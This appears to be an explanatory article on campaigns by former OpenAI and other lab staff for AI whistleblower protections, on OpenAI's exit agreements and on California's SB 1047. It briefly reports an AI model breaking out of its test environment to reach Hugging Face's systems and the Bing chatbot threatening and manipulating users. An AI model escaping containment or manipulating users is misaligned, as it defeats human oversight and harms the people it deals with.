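# Former AI lab employees and the campaign for whistleblower protections in California and New York AI safety laws

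## Secrecy agreements, whistleblower law and the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

Since 2024, former employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, most visibly OpenAI, have campaigned for laws in California and New York that would protect insiders who report dangers and require developers to publish their plans for preventing severe harm. Legislators put these ideas into three bills. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act became law in 2025, and the state amended it in 2026. At some stage of drafting, each bill contained a whistleblower clause, which forbids employers to silence or punish people who report specified dangers or violations.

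A frontier AI company, often called a lab, trains general-purpose models with more computing power than almost anyone else can afford. Its staff see a model before the public does and know how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities, how well the company guards it against theft, and whether the company cut testing short to meet a launch date. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which stated that companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with anyone else.

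Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee and one of the letter's thirteen signatories, gave a hypothetical example in a statement that thezvi reproduced in the newsletter post *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has a written plan, the Preparedness Framework, for testing its models for severe risks. In Hilton's example, commercial pressure leaves the testing team too little time to complete those tests. The team knows that the company is about to break a public commitment, but outsiders have no good way to tell, and the team may have nobody to turn to except the company itself.

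### California's general whistleblower law

OpenAI and many of its competitors have their offices in California, where one statute protects whistleblowers in every industry. California Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024) forbids employers to adopt rules that prevent employees from making certain reports, or to dismiss, demote or otherwise penalize employees who make them. It also protects employees from retaliation if their employer believes they have made a report or may make one. Employees may refuse to take part in illegal activity.

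The protection covers only reports of a violation of a state or federal statute, or a failure to comply with a local, state or federal rule. The employee may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and may testify before a public body holding an inquiry. The permitted recipients do not include journalists or the general public.

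Employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation, so a mistaken report is still protected if the belief was reasonable. An employer who retaliates faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which goes to the employee, and a court may add attorney's fees. The section makes an exception for trade secrets, whose confidentiality employers can still enforce. That exception could matter a good deal at an AI company, which may regard much of what a safety researcher knows as a trade secret. The section's last amendment took effect in January 2024, and a later copy, California Labor Code's *§ 1102.5* (2026), records no further change.

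The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the later California act, describes two limits of the section that matter especially at AI companies. The section covers employees but not contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack their models in search of flaws and to run safety evaluations. It also protects only reports of unlawful conduct. New York's general statute, Labor Law section 740, is broader on both counts, covering contractors and reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

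A 2026 incident illustrates the second limit. During a test of its hacking abilities, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. Section 1102.5 alone might not have, because running a risky test in a poorly secured environment breaks no obvious statute, and a warning about a break-in that has not yet happened does not readily "disclose" a violation. The employee could argue that the intrusion, if it happened, would break computer-crime law, but would probably have to win that argument in court after losing the job.

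### OpenAI's exit agreements

Private contracts further restricted speech. Technology start-ups commonly pay employees partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units that vest (become the employee's own) over time. At OpenAI, these units could make up most of what an employee owned, and the company used them as leverage over people who left.

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. In a public statement that thezvi reproduced, he said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly in its attempt to build AI systems "generally smarter than humans". When he left, OpenAI asked him to sign paperwork with a non-disparagement clause, which would bar him from criticising the company. He understood from the documents and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. He and his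 wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more, and he told the company he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical.

Time put the equity at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated on the forum LessWrong that it would have made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and confirmed that this total included the equity. He also pointed out that refusing had not made him entirely free to speak, because it spared him new confidentiality obligations but left in place those he had accepted when he joined.

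On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit terms in Vox. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her account that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed breached it. The ban on acknowledging it helps to explain why the practice stayed hidden, since people who had signed could not tell colleagues what terms to expect.

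Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the exit documents should not have contained such a provision, and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Vox published internal documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and Piper found passages in them that gave the company very wide discretion. His signature shows that he was given the papers, though not that he read every passage. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

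On 23 May OpenAI backed down and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its exit paperwork and to release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the person. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress. The message also covered other non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms that former employees might have signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles.

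*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* questioned how completely OpenAI had released its former employees, because so few people had publicly confirmed their release. Piper, who had followed the matter most closely, was "quite confident" that OpenAI had widely retracted the contract. About half a dozen former employees she had previously been in touch with had all told her that they had been released. Comments collected by thezvi suggest a more ordinary reason for the silence. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email that released him from the promise not to criticise the company but did not clearly release him from the promise to keep the agreement secret. He said nothing in public until OpenAI gave him permission. William Saunders, who left later, reported an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which states an intention but does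 not release him.

OpenAI's promise on equity left it with other leverage over former employees. CNBC found that in at least two of the sales OpenAI arranged, former employees could sell up to $2 million of their units and current employees up to $10 million. The terms also let the company buy out a former employee's units at fair market value whenever it chose. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity or forced anyone to sell for nothing, and that everyone would receive the same offers. It said it did not "expect to change" that policy, wording that is again weaker than a binding commitment.

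Beth Barnes, who had signed the exit agreement and went on to work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out that a non-disparagement clause matters only when the critic relies on public information. Anything a person saw inside the company is covered by the ordinary confidentiality agreement, which remained in force after OpenAI backed down. She also thought that the companies' informal power over research collaborations, and over the colleagues a critic leaves behind, discouraged criticism more than the threat of financial penalties did.

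### The letter of June 2024

The thirteen published their letter on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's retreat. Seven signed by name. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind after an earlier period at Anthropic. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously, as did two former ones. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

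The signatories based their case on the gap in whistleblower law. Ordinary protections deal with illegal activity, they wrote, while governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that concerned them. Confidentiality agreements meanwhile left them free to complain only to the companies that might be failing to act. They addressed their four requests to the companies and did not call for a statute:

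1. A company should neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and it should not punish such criticism by interfering with pay that a person has already earned.
2. A company should provide a channel, with anonymity that can be verified, through which current and former staff can take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
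3. A company should support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns about its technology with the public, as well as with the board, regulators and the independent organisation, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. A company should not retaliate against current or former staff who make confidential information about risk public after other routes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should use it first; until then they should keep the freedom to go to the public.

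Each request goes beyond section 1102.5. The statute bars employers from blocking reports of violations to the authorities, but it does not protect someone who criticises a lawful product in a newspaper or require employers to build a reporting channel. The third and fourth requests also cover statements to the public. The fourth would protect some disclosures of confidential material, whereas the statute has an exception for trade secrets. All four apply to "risk-related" concerns, a phrase that the signatories did not define and that is much broader than violations of law.

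The signatories also wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, described his own case in a podcast interview. By his account, which thezvi summarised, he wrote a memo on the company's weak protection against espionage and shared it with the board after a serious security incident, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for it. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of only warning him. The official reason was that he had leaked information. More than a week after the interview, thezvi noted, OpenAI had not responded. If his account is accurate, Aschenbrenner lost his job partly because he raised a concern through a conventional internal channel. Section 1102.5 would have helped him only if he had reasonable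 cause to think that the poor security broke some law.

### The companies' answers and the critics

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Her statement did not address any of the letter's four requests. Platformer's newsletter column *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published on the day of the letter, reported that OpenAI had created a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously. This met part of the second request, which also asked for a route to regulators and to an independent body. Google declined to comment.

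Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee writing on his own account, gave a fuller reply. He accepted that whistleblower protections must exist in some form and that the public needs to hear about the risks of advanced AI. He objected to the fourth request, which he thought would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential material on their own judgement. He argued that this could be dangerous in itself and would also upset an informal bargain under which the laboratories let staff voice alarm in public as long as they kept company secrets. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later disclose what they had heard. He would have preferred a request limited to discussion of risk without confidential material.

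Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed the prediction, saying that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing that her concerns could delay or stop the launch. Her example concerns objections raised inside the company, so it does not settle how colleagues would treat someone who reserved the right to go public. Achiam overstated his case against the text, since the signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should try an adequate channel first. His criticism that the request was underdefined was stronger, because the text does not specify who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed. According to thezvi, Saunders and Ziegler replied that the fallback of going public gave companies an incentive to build a good channel, which a company would probably never do if it faced no consequence for lacking one. thezvi agreed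 with the aim and thought that the first three requests should be uncontroversial, but concluded that the fourth went too far.

Platformer complained instead that the signatories had revealed very little. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The column included the signatories' explanation that agreements with their employers stopped them from saying more. Kokotajlo's remark about his continuing confidentiality obligations supports that explanation, but outsiders cannot test it. It also does not account for the column's other objection, that such letters contain little about what safe development would look like, because a former employee could describe that without disclosing a secret.

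Nanda replied that he had signed the letter without having anything to warn about at his current or former employers. He held that any company trying to build AI this powerful must earn the public's trust, and that a protected right to blow the whistle was a first step. On this view the signatories were requesting a procedure, so the absence of allegations does little to weaken the letter. Their absence did hurt the letter politically, because sceptics could treat it as one more warning without evidence.

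Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, urged the companies to adopt the four principles. In a CNN article summarised by thezvi, he also wrote that Altman's apology and the restoration of Kokotajlo's equity had drawn attention away from OpenAI's conduct. Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose the equity, and OpenAI restored it after publicity, without an order from a court or regulator. Lessig also pointed out that workers can report illegal activity but have nothing to report when unsafe conduct is legal. Legislators could close that gap by making the unsafe conduct unlawful, which would bring it within section 1102.5, or by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone had broken a law. California's legislature was already considering SB 1047 when the letter appeared, and Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in defence of the bill later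 that summer.

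## The employee protections and transparency duties in California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have turned safety practices that AI companies had adopted voluntarily into legal duties, so an employee who reported a company for neglecting them would be reporting a violation of law. Its final version would also have protected some reports of dangers that broke no law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between that text and the one that went to Governor Newsom on 9 September (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so none of it took effect (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier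 Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

The final bill applied to developers of "covered models", which in most cases meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power, so the bill was aimed at the next generation. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar severity.

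### What developers would have had to do and disclose

Before training a covered model, a company would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework, similar to OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would apply and when it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company would also have had to carry out the protocol as written and make named senior staff responsible for compliance.

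In the February version, the company had to give a copy of the protocol only to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office. The final version required the company to publish the protocol, with redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The company also had to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General, who could demand the full text.

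From January 2026 the company would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, subject to the same limits on redaction. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance that assessed the harms the model might cause, estimated the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and explained how the officer had verified compliance. The company would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

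Safety incidents had to reach the Attorney General within 72 hours of the company learning of them. The bill counted four kinds of event, and only when they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm:

- a covered model acting autonomously without a user's request;
- theft, escape or unauthorised use of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
- critical failure of the controls on a model;
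- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

Employees mattered to enforcement because the state would otherwise have depended on documents from the company and from an auditor the company paid. If a company's protocol had included the tests that the team in Jacob Hilton's example had no time to finish, skipping them would have violated SB 1047, and the team could have reported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo would also have had a stronger legal basis, because the bill required developers to take reasonable precautions against sophisticated attackers, so poor security at a company training a covered model could have been a violation of law.

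### What the whistleblower clause covered

The February clause was explicitly based on section 1102.5 and added little to it. It barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to tell the Attorney General about breaches of the bill's safety duties, and from retaliating against those who did. Section 1102.5 would have covered such reports anyway. The clause's main addition was to let the Attorney General publish a complaint in the public interest. The final clause was several times longer and went well beyond existing law.

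The February text of SB 1047 did not define "employee". The final text adopted a general Labor Code definition and added corporate officers, along with contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm". It would therefore have protected an outside specialist hired to test a model for dangerous abilities, whom section 1102.5 does not protect. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review thought that covering contractors would better protect the people with direct information about safety problems. SB 53 later used a similar phrase to limit which employees its clause covers. The SB 1047 definition does not mention former employees, although the June letter had asked for protection for both current and former staff.

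The February version of SB 1047 protected employees only when they reported that the developer was breaking the bill's safety duties. The final version also protected reports that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The employer had to be a developer of a covered model or one of its contractors, but the reported model could be a smaller one. Both versions required the employee to have reasonable cause to believe what they reported, the standard in section 1102.5.

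This addition addressed the June letter's central complaint, but only for the most serious dangers. A warning about an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in 2026 might not have met the critical-harm test, in which case the employee would have had to argue that the poor containment breached the company's protocol or its other duties under the bill.

The final clause added the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, as a recipient of employee reports alongside the Attorney General. Either could publish a complaint or pass it to the governor, after removing confidential information and anything likely to endanger the public. The clause did not protect employees who went to a journalist or to an independent expert organisation of the kind the letter had proposed.

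SB 1047's whistleblower clause would have barred developers from using terms of employment, or trying to enforce them, to stop a protected report. A company that punished an employee for going to the Attorney General could not have used a confidentiality agreement as a defence, and the clause, unlike section 1102.5, contained no exception for trade secrets. It did not ban non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI's exit terms could not have blocked a report to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, but the clause would not have freed people who had signed them to criticise the company in a newspaper. The final text also barred false or misleading statements about the safety protocol, but only where they already violated state law.

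Both versions of the bill required developers to tell everyone working on covered models about their rights. Under the final version, a company could do this by posting a notice in every workplace and giving an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or by sending all employees a written notice each year and obtaining their acknowledgement.

The final bill required companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which the February text did not include. Employees, including those of contractors working on covered models, could use it to report violations of law, misleading statements about the protocol or a failure to disclose known risks to employees. They needed only a good-faith belief, a lower bar than reasonable cause. The company had to give the employee monthly updates on its investigation, keep the records for seven years, and share each report at least quarterly with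 officers and directors whom the report did not implicate.

The channel would have met part of the letter's second request, since concerns would have reached the board. But the clause expressly banned retaliation only for reports to the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner. The text implied that internal reports were also protected but did not specify how, so an employee who reported a danger that broke no law, and did so only inside the company, might have had no specific provision to rely on.

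Under SB 1047, an employee could have asked a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case proceeds and might, for example, restore a lost job. The Attorney General could have sued for damages, legal fees and the civil penalty in section 1102.5. That penalty would have applied only if the violation also breached the Labor Code, and punishing an employee for reporting a danger that broke no law might not have. The penalty would have gone into a state enforcement fund instead of to the employee.

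### The summer amendments and Anthropic's requests

Much of the clause's expansion came in early summer. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill on 18 June, the clause still protected only reports to the Attorney General that a developer was out of compliance. The committee recorded Wiener's commitment to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand the protections. The bill included contractors and the Labor Commissioner by 23 July, when Anthropic objected to the role it gave them. The intervening versions are dated 20 June and 3 July.

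The privacy committee also removed an exemption that had been in the bill since February. It would have freed developers from most of the duties if they certified, before training a model, that they could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that nobody could test a model that did not yet exist. Without the exemption, every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model's risks. The committee also required outside audits from 2028. Later amendments moved the start date to 2026.

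Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, about the bill. Anthropic (2024) agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk and that they should have to publish safety protocols. It opposed letting the state dictate the contents of those protocols and impose large penalties before any harm had occurred. It said its own protocol had taken months to write and still proved ambiguous when first applied to a product launch. It proposed that companies choose their own safeguards, be accountable to the state for describing them honestly, and face liability if a deficient protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

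The letter's two requests on the whistleblower clause followed from this model. It asked that the clause protect only reports of false statements about a protocol or failures to follow it, arguing that the existing wording could encourage "spurious" complaints that leaked intellectual property or disrupted companies. It also asked for every reference to contractors and subcontractors to be removed, arguing that the wording might cover anyone from data labellers to food vendors.

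| Anthropic's request | Outcome in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit the whistleblower clause to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Not met; reports of lawful dangers kept their protection |
| Remove contractors and subcontractors from the clause | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not met; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Drop the duty of computing providers to identify customers able to train a covered model | Not met |
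| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, though a Board of Frontier Models remained |
| Delete the rules on uniform pricing | Met |
| Remove references to perjury | Met; a signed statement replaced the sworn certification |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Met |
| Weigh the protocol's quality when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Met |
| Restrict enforcement before harm occurs | Partly met; the largest penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders |

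The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported in mid-August that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. They did so for the enforcement scheme, but far less for employee protections. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. The letter also listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse" among the concerns the amendments had not addressed. Anthropic nonetheless thought the remaining burdens would be manageable if the state applied the law judiciously.

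The risk of leaks was smaller than the letter suggested, because the clause protected disclosure only to two state officials, who had to remove confidential material before publishing anything. The objection about contractors was stronger. Individual contractors counted as employees only if they worked on critical harm, but the ban on silencing and retaliation applied to contracting firms as employers without any such limit. The deeper disagreement was over dangers that broke no law. Under Anthropic's model, a company would write its own protocol, so an employee who thought the protocol inadequate would have had nothing to report under the narrower clause.

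### Who sponsored and drafted the bill

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are outside groups that propose or promote it. Wiener was the author, and the California Legislature's April print lists Senators Roth and Stern as coauthors. The sponsors were three advocacy organisations: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

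The bill's texts, the June committee analysis and Anthropic's letter do not name any former lab employee as having drafted or proposed any of the wording. The original clause cannot have been a response to the "Right to Warn" campaign, since Wiener introduced it two months before Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and four months before the campaign's letter appeared. The "Right to Warn" letter may have influenced the later expansion of the clause. The privacy committee opened its analysis with a long quotation from the letter and presented the bill as a way to strengthen the companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know, although it mistakenly described all the signatories as OpenAI staff. This is evidence that the letter influenced how legislators argued for the bill, but the best-documented influence on the wording from inside the industry came from Anthropic, whose requests would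 have narrowed the whistleblower clause.

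## Former employees answer OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047

OpenAI came out against SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, as the bill neared its final votes in the legislature. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from the company earlier that year, responded the next day. In June they had asked AI companies to change their own conduct, but now they were arguing for legislation that their former employer opposed.

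### OpenAI's letter to Wiener

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the company's letter to Senator Wiener and copied it to Newsom and the members of the Assembly. In May he had apologised to former staff over the exit agreements. OpenAI (2024) supported "the intent behind some of" SB 1047's provisions and thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussion. Its main objection was that a state was the wrong level of government to regulate the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks that the bill dealt with. The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General and a role to a new Board of Frontier Models. Kwon argued that the expertise on such threats sits in federal departments and intelligence agencies, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread it too thinly.

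Kwon also argued that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, which would weaken the United States against China. He added that federal action was already under way. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI that October, and Congress was considering several bills. Kwon accepted that states could legislate on narrower subjects, such as bias in hiring and deepfakes.

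OpenAI's letter did not mention whistleblowers. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive told Newsom that the bill's employee protections were too broad. OpenAI opposed the whole bill, so its silence does not mean that it accepted the protections. But legislators had no criticism of them from the company whose exit agreements had made the silencing of AI staff a public issue.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had failed to criticise "a single provision of the bill" and had acknowledged that companies could implement it, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His first claim was nearly right, because although Kwon named the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the Board, he objected to a state running them and did not discuss their content. The second claim went further than Kwon's letter, in which he took no position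 on whether companies could comply. In a press release, which Longterm Wiki summarises, Wiener also answered the national security argument with endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Their support shows that defence specialists did not all share OpenAI's view, but not whether California could hire the experts it would need.

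### What Saunders and Kokotajlo defended

In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. The bill's supporters posted the text on their campaign site as *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), dated 23 August. The two men said they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and resigned after losing trust that it would develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's lobbying against the bill.

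In arguing for whistleblower protection, the former employees wrote that staff will know before anyone else when a developer does something seriously unsafe, so silencing them puts everyone at risk. They praised the bill for requiring developers to publish a safety protocol, protecting employees who warn the Attorney General about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowing penalties when a company misleads the public and harm or an imminent threat follows.

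They also defended the clause's limits, arguing that the bill kept legitimate trade secrets safe because it protected only disclosures to government officials and let companies redact sensitive material. In June both men had asked for broader protection, including for staff who went to the public as a last resort. The clause they defended in August did not include that protection, and they did not say whether they had changed their minds or were backing the best text available.

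### Whether to wait for Congress

Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that the federal measures OpenAI listed were "woefully inadequate", because they did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They also thought Congress would not fill the gap. As evidence, they linked to a Punchbowl News report about Steve Scalise, then the Republican House majority leader, and quoted Anthropic's judgement that "Congressional action will not occur in the necessary window of time". They added that if Congress did legislate later, its law could override California's.

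Kwon's own descriptions of the three federal bills support the first point. As he described them, none would have imposed a duty on developers or protected their employees. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to test AI models, and the other two concerned access to research resources and AI education. One leader's statement was weaker evidence for the prediction about Congress, but the prediction has proved correct. None of the three bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order the same month. In 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still advising Congress on how to write its first AI whistleblower law. In its later *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI again called consistent federal guidelines the best way to encourage innovation and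 stay ahead of China.

Kwon's argument about expertise has held up better, and the former employees did not answer it. Under SB 1047, employees would have taken their reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, neither of whom specialises in AI. Saunders himself told senators a few weeks later that people inside the companies need to reach someone who understands the problem and can act on it. Kwon's concern was a good reason to give the state offices technical staff, or to add a federal channel when Congress was ready to create one, but a weaker reason to have no channel in the meantime.

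### Whether companies would leave California

Kwon based his warning about relocation on Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, who had written to Wiener of "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions" or withhold their models from California. Other opponents made similar predictions. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. More than 130 start-up founders and the incubator Y Combinator warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

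Saunders and Kokotajlo called these fears contrived. They wrote that OpenAI had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not carried it out. They added that California remained the best place in the world for AI research, and that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

The last argument was the strongest, because a company that moved its headquarters to Texas and kept its Californian customers would gain nothing. But it did not rule out Lofgren's other possibility, that a developer might keep a model off the Californian market. The European comparison was weaker evidence than the two men claimed, because the AI Act had entered into force only three weeks earlier and its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. Companies had not yet had to choose between complying and leaving.

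Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody can directly test the prediction that it would drive AI companies out of California. The nearest evidence comes from SB 53, the lighter act he signed a year later. Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* reported at the signing that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were based in California, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That figure describes the industry before SB 53 took effect, and it may come from an older list, since Newsom had used the same number in his 2024 veto message. Even so, OpenAI and Meta had both opposed SB 1047 and were still in California after another year of legislation aimed at them, which is modest evidence against the idea that this kind of regulation drives companies out.

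### What voluntary commitments were worth

Both sides agreed that OpenAI had already promised much of what the bill required. Kwon wrote that the federal commitments had reinforced OpenAI's existing practices and offered a "valuable framework" for the industry. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that developers had "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in their commitments to the White House and at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The main difference, they wrote, was that SB 1047 would force companies to show the public that they were keeping their word. Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise described the bill in a press release as one that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

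"Largely" was a slight overstatement, because the bill's yearly outside audit and its whistleblower clause both went beyond the pledges. But if OpenAI meant to keep its promises, the parts of SB 1047 that repeated them should have added little burden, and Kwon did not explain why a promise acceptable to the White House became harmful when the Attorney General could enforce it.

Testimony at a US Senate hearing that September shows why insiders put little faith in companies' promises. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) reproduces the testimony of David Evan Harris, who worked on Facebook's and Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams from 2018 to 2023. Harris recalled that in 2018 Facebook chose to show fewer viral videos for the good of its users. TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook went back to much the same videos to compete. In his account, the voluntary rule failed because it bound only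 one competitor.

Senator Josh Hawley read out Sam Altman's earlier assurance to the Senate that OpenAI tested extensively, brought in outside experts and built in safeguards before each release. He asked Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023, whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could be accurately described that way, but the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and whether the safety team joined at the start or received the product a couple of weeks before launch. A company can therefore keep a vaguely worded promise while doing far less than the public imagines, and often only its staff can see the difference.

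Saunders and Kokotajlo also accused OpenAI of bad faith. They quoted Altman's assurance that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", taken from Elon Musk's court complaint against the company, and recalled that Altman had called for government intervention in testimony to Congress. A company can consistently support a federal law and oppose a state one, so the testimony is weak evidence of bad faith. The earlier assurance is harder to reconcile with Kwon's letter, because Altman did not limit it to federal rules.

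They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden". They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but did not say in the letter which ones. These may well have included its request for a much narrower whistleblower clause.

### The incidents they cited

Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that OpenAI had "not given the public reason for confidence", citing a series of incidents, most with links to press reports. The evidence for these incidents varies widely.

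The list began with OpenAI's exit agreements, which had threatened departing employees' equity. OpenAI had withdrawn the threat in May after Vox published the company's internal documents. The threat was the best-documented item on the list, and Saunders repeated the account under oath in September.

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that GPT-4 "was deployed prematurely in India in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures", linking to the New York Times article that had accompanied the June letter. Toner gave more detail in September. She told senators that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board to review uses of OpenAI's models, and that soon after the board was set up, Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. She called this a "breach by Microsoft". She referred to public reporting and did not claim to have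 seen it happen, but she had been an OpenAI director for much of that period. Saunders and Kokotajlo's sentence did not mention Microsoft, which made the episode look more like OpenAI's own decision than Toner's account suggests.

The former employees wrote in their letter that OpenAI had supplied the technology for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which then "threatened and attempted to manipulate users". Time and the New York Times had reported the chatbot's behaviour in early 2023, so the claim does not rest on the letter alone. But Microsoft ran the product, and the former employees did not identify any rule or promise that OpenAI broke by supplying the technology.

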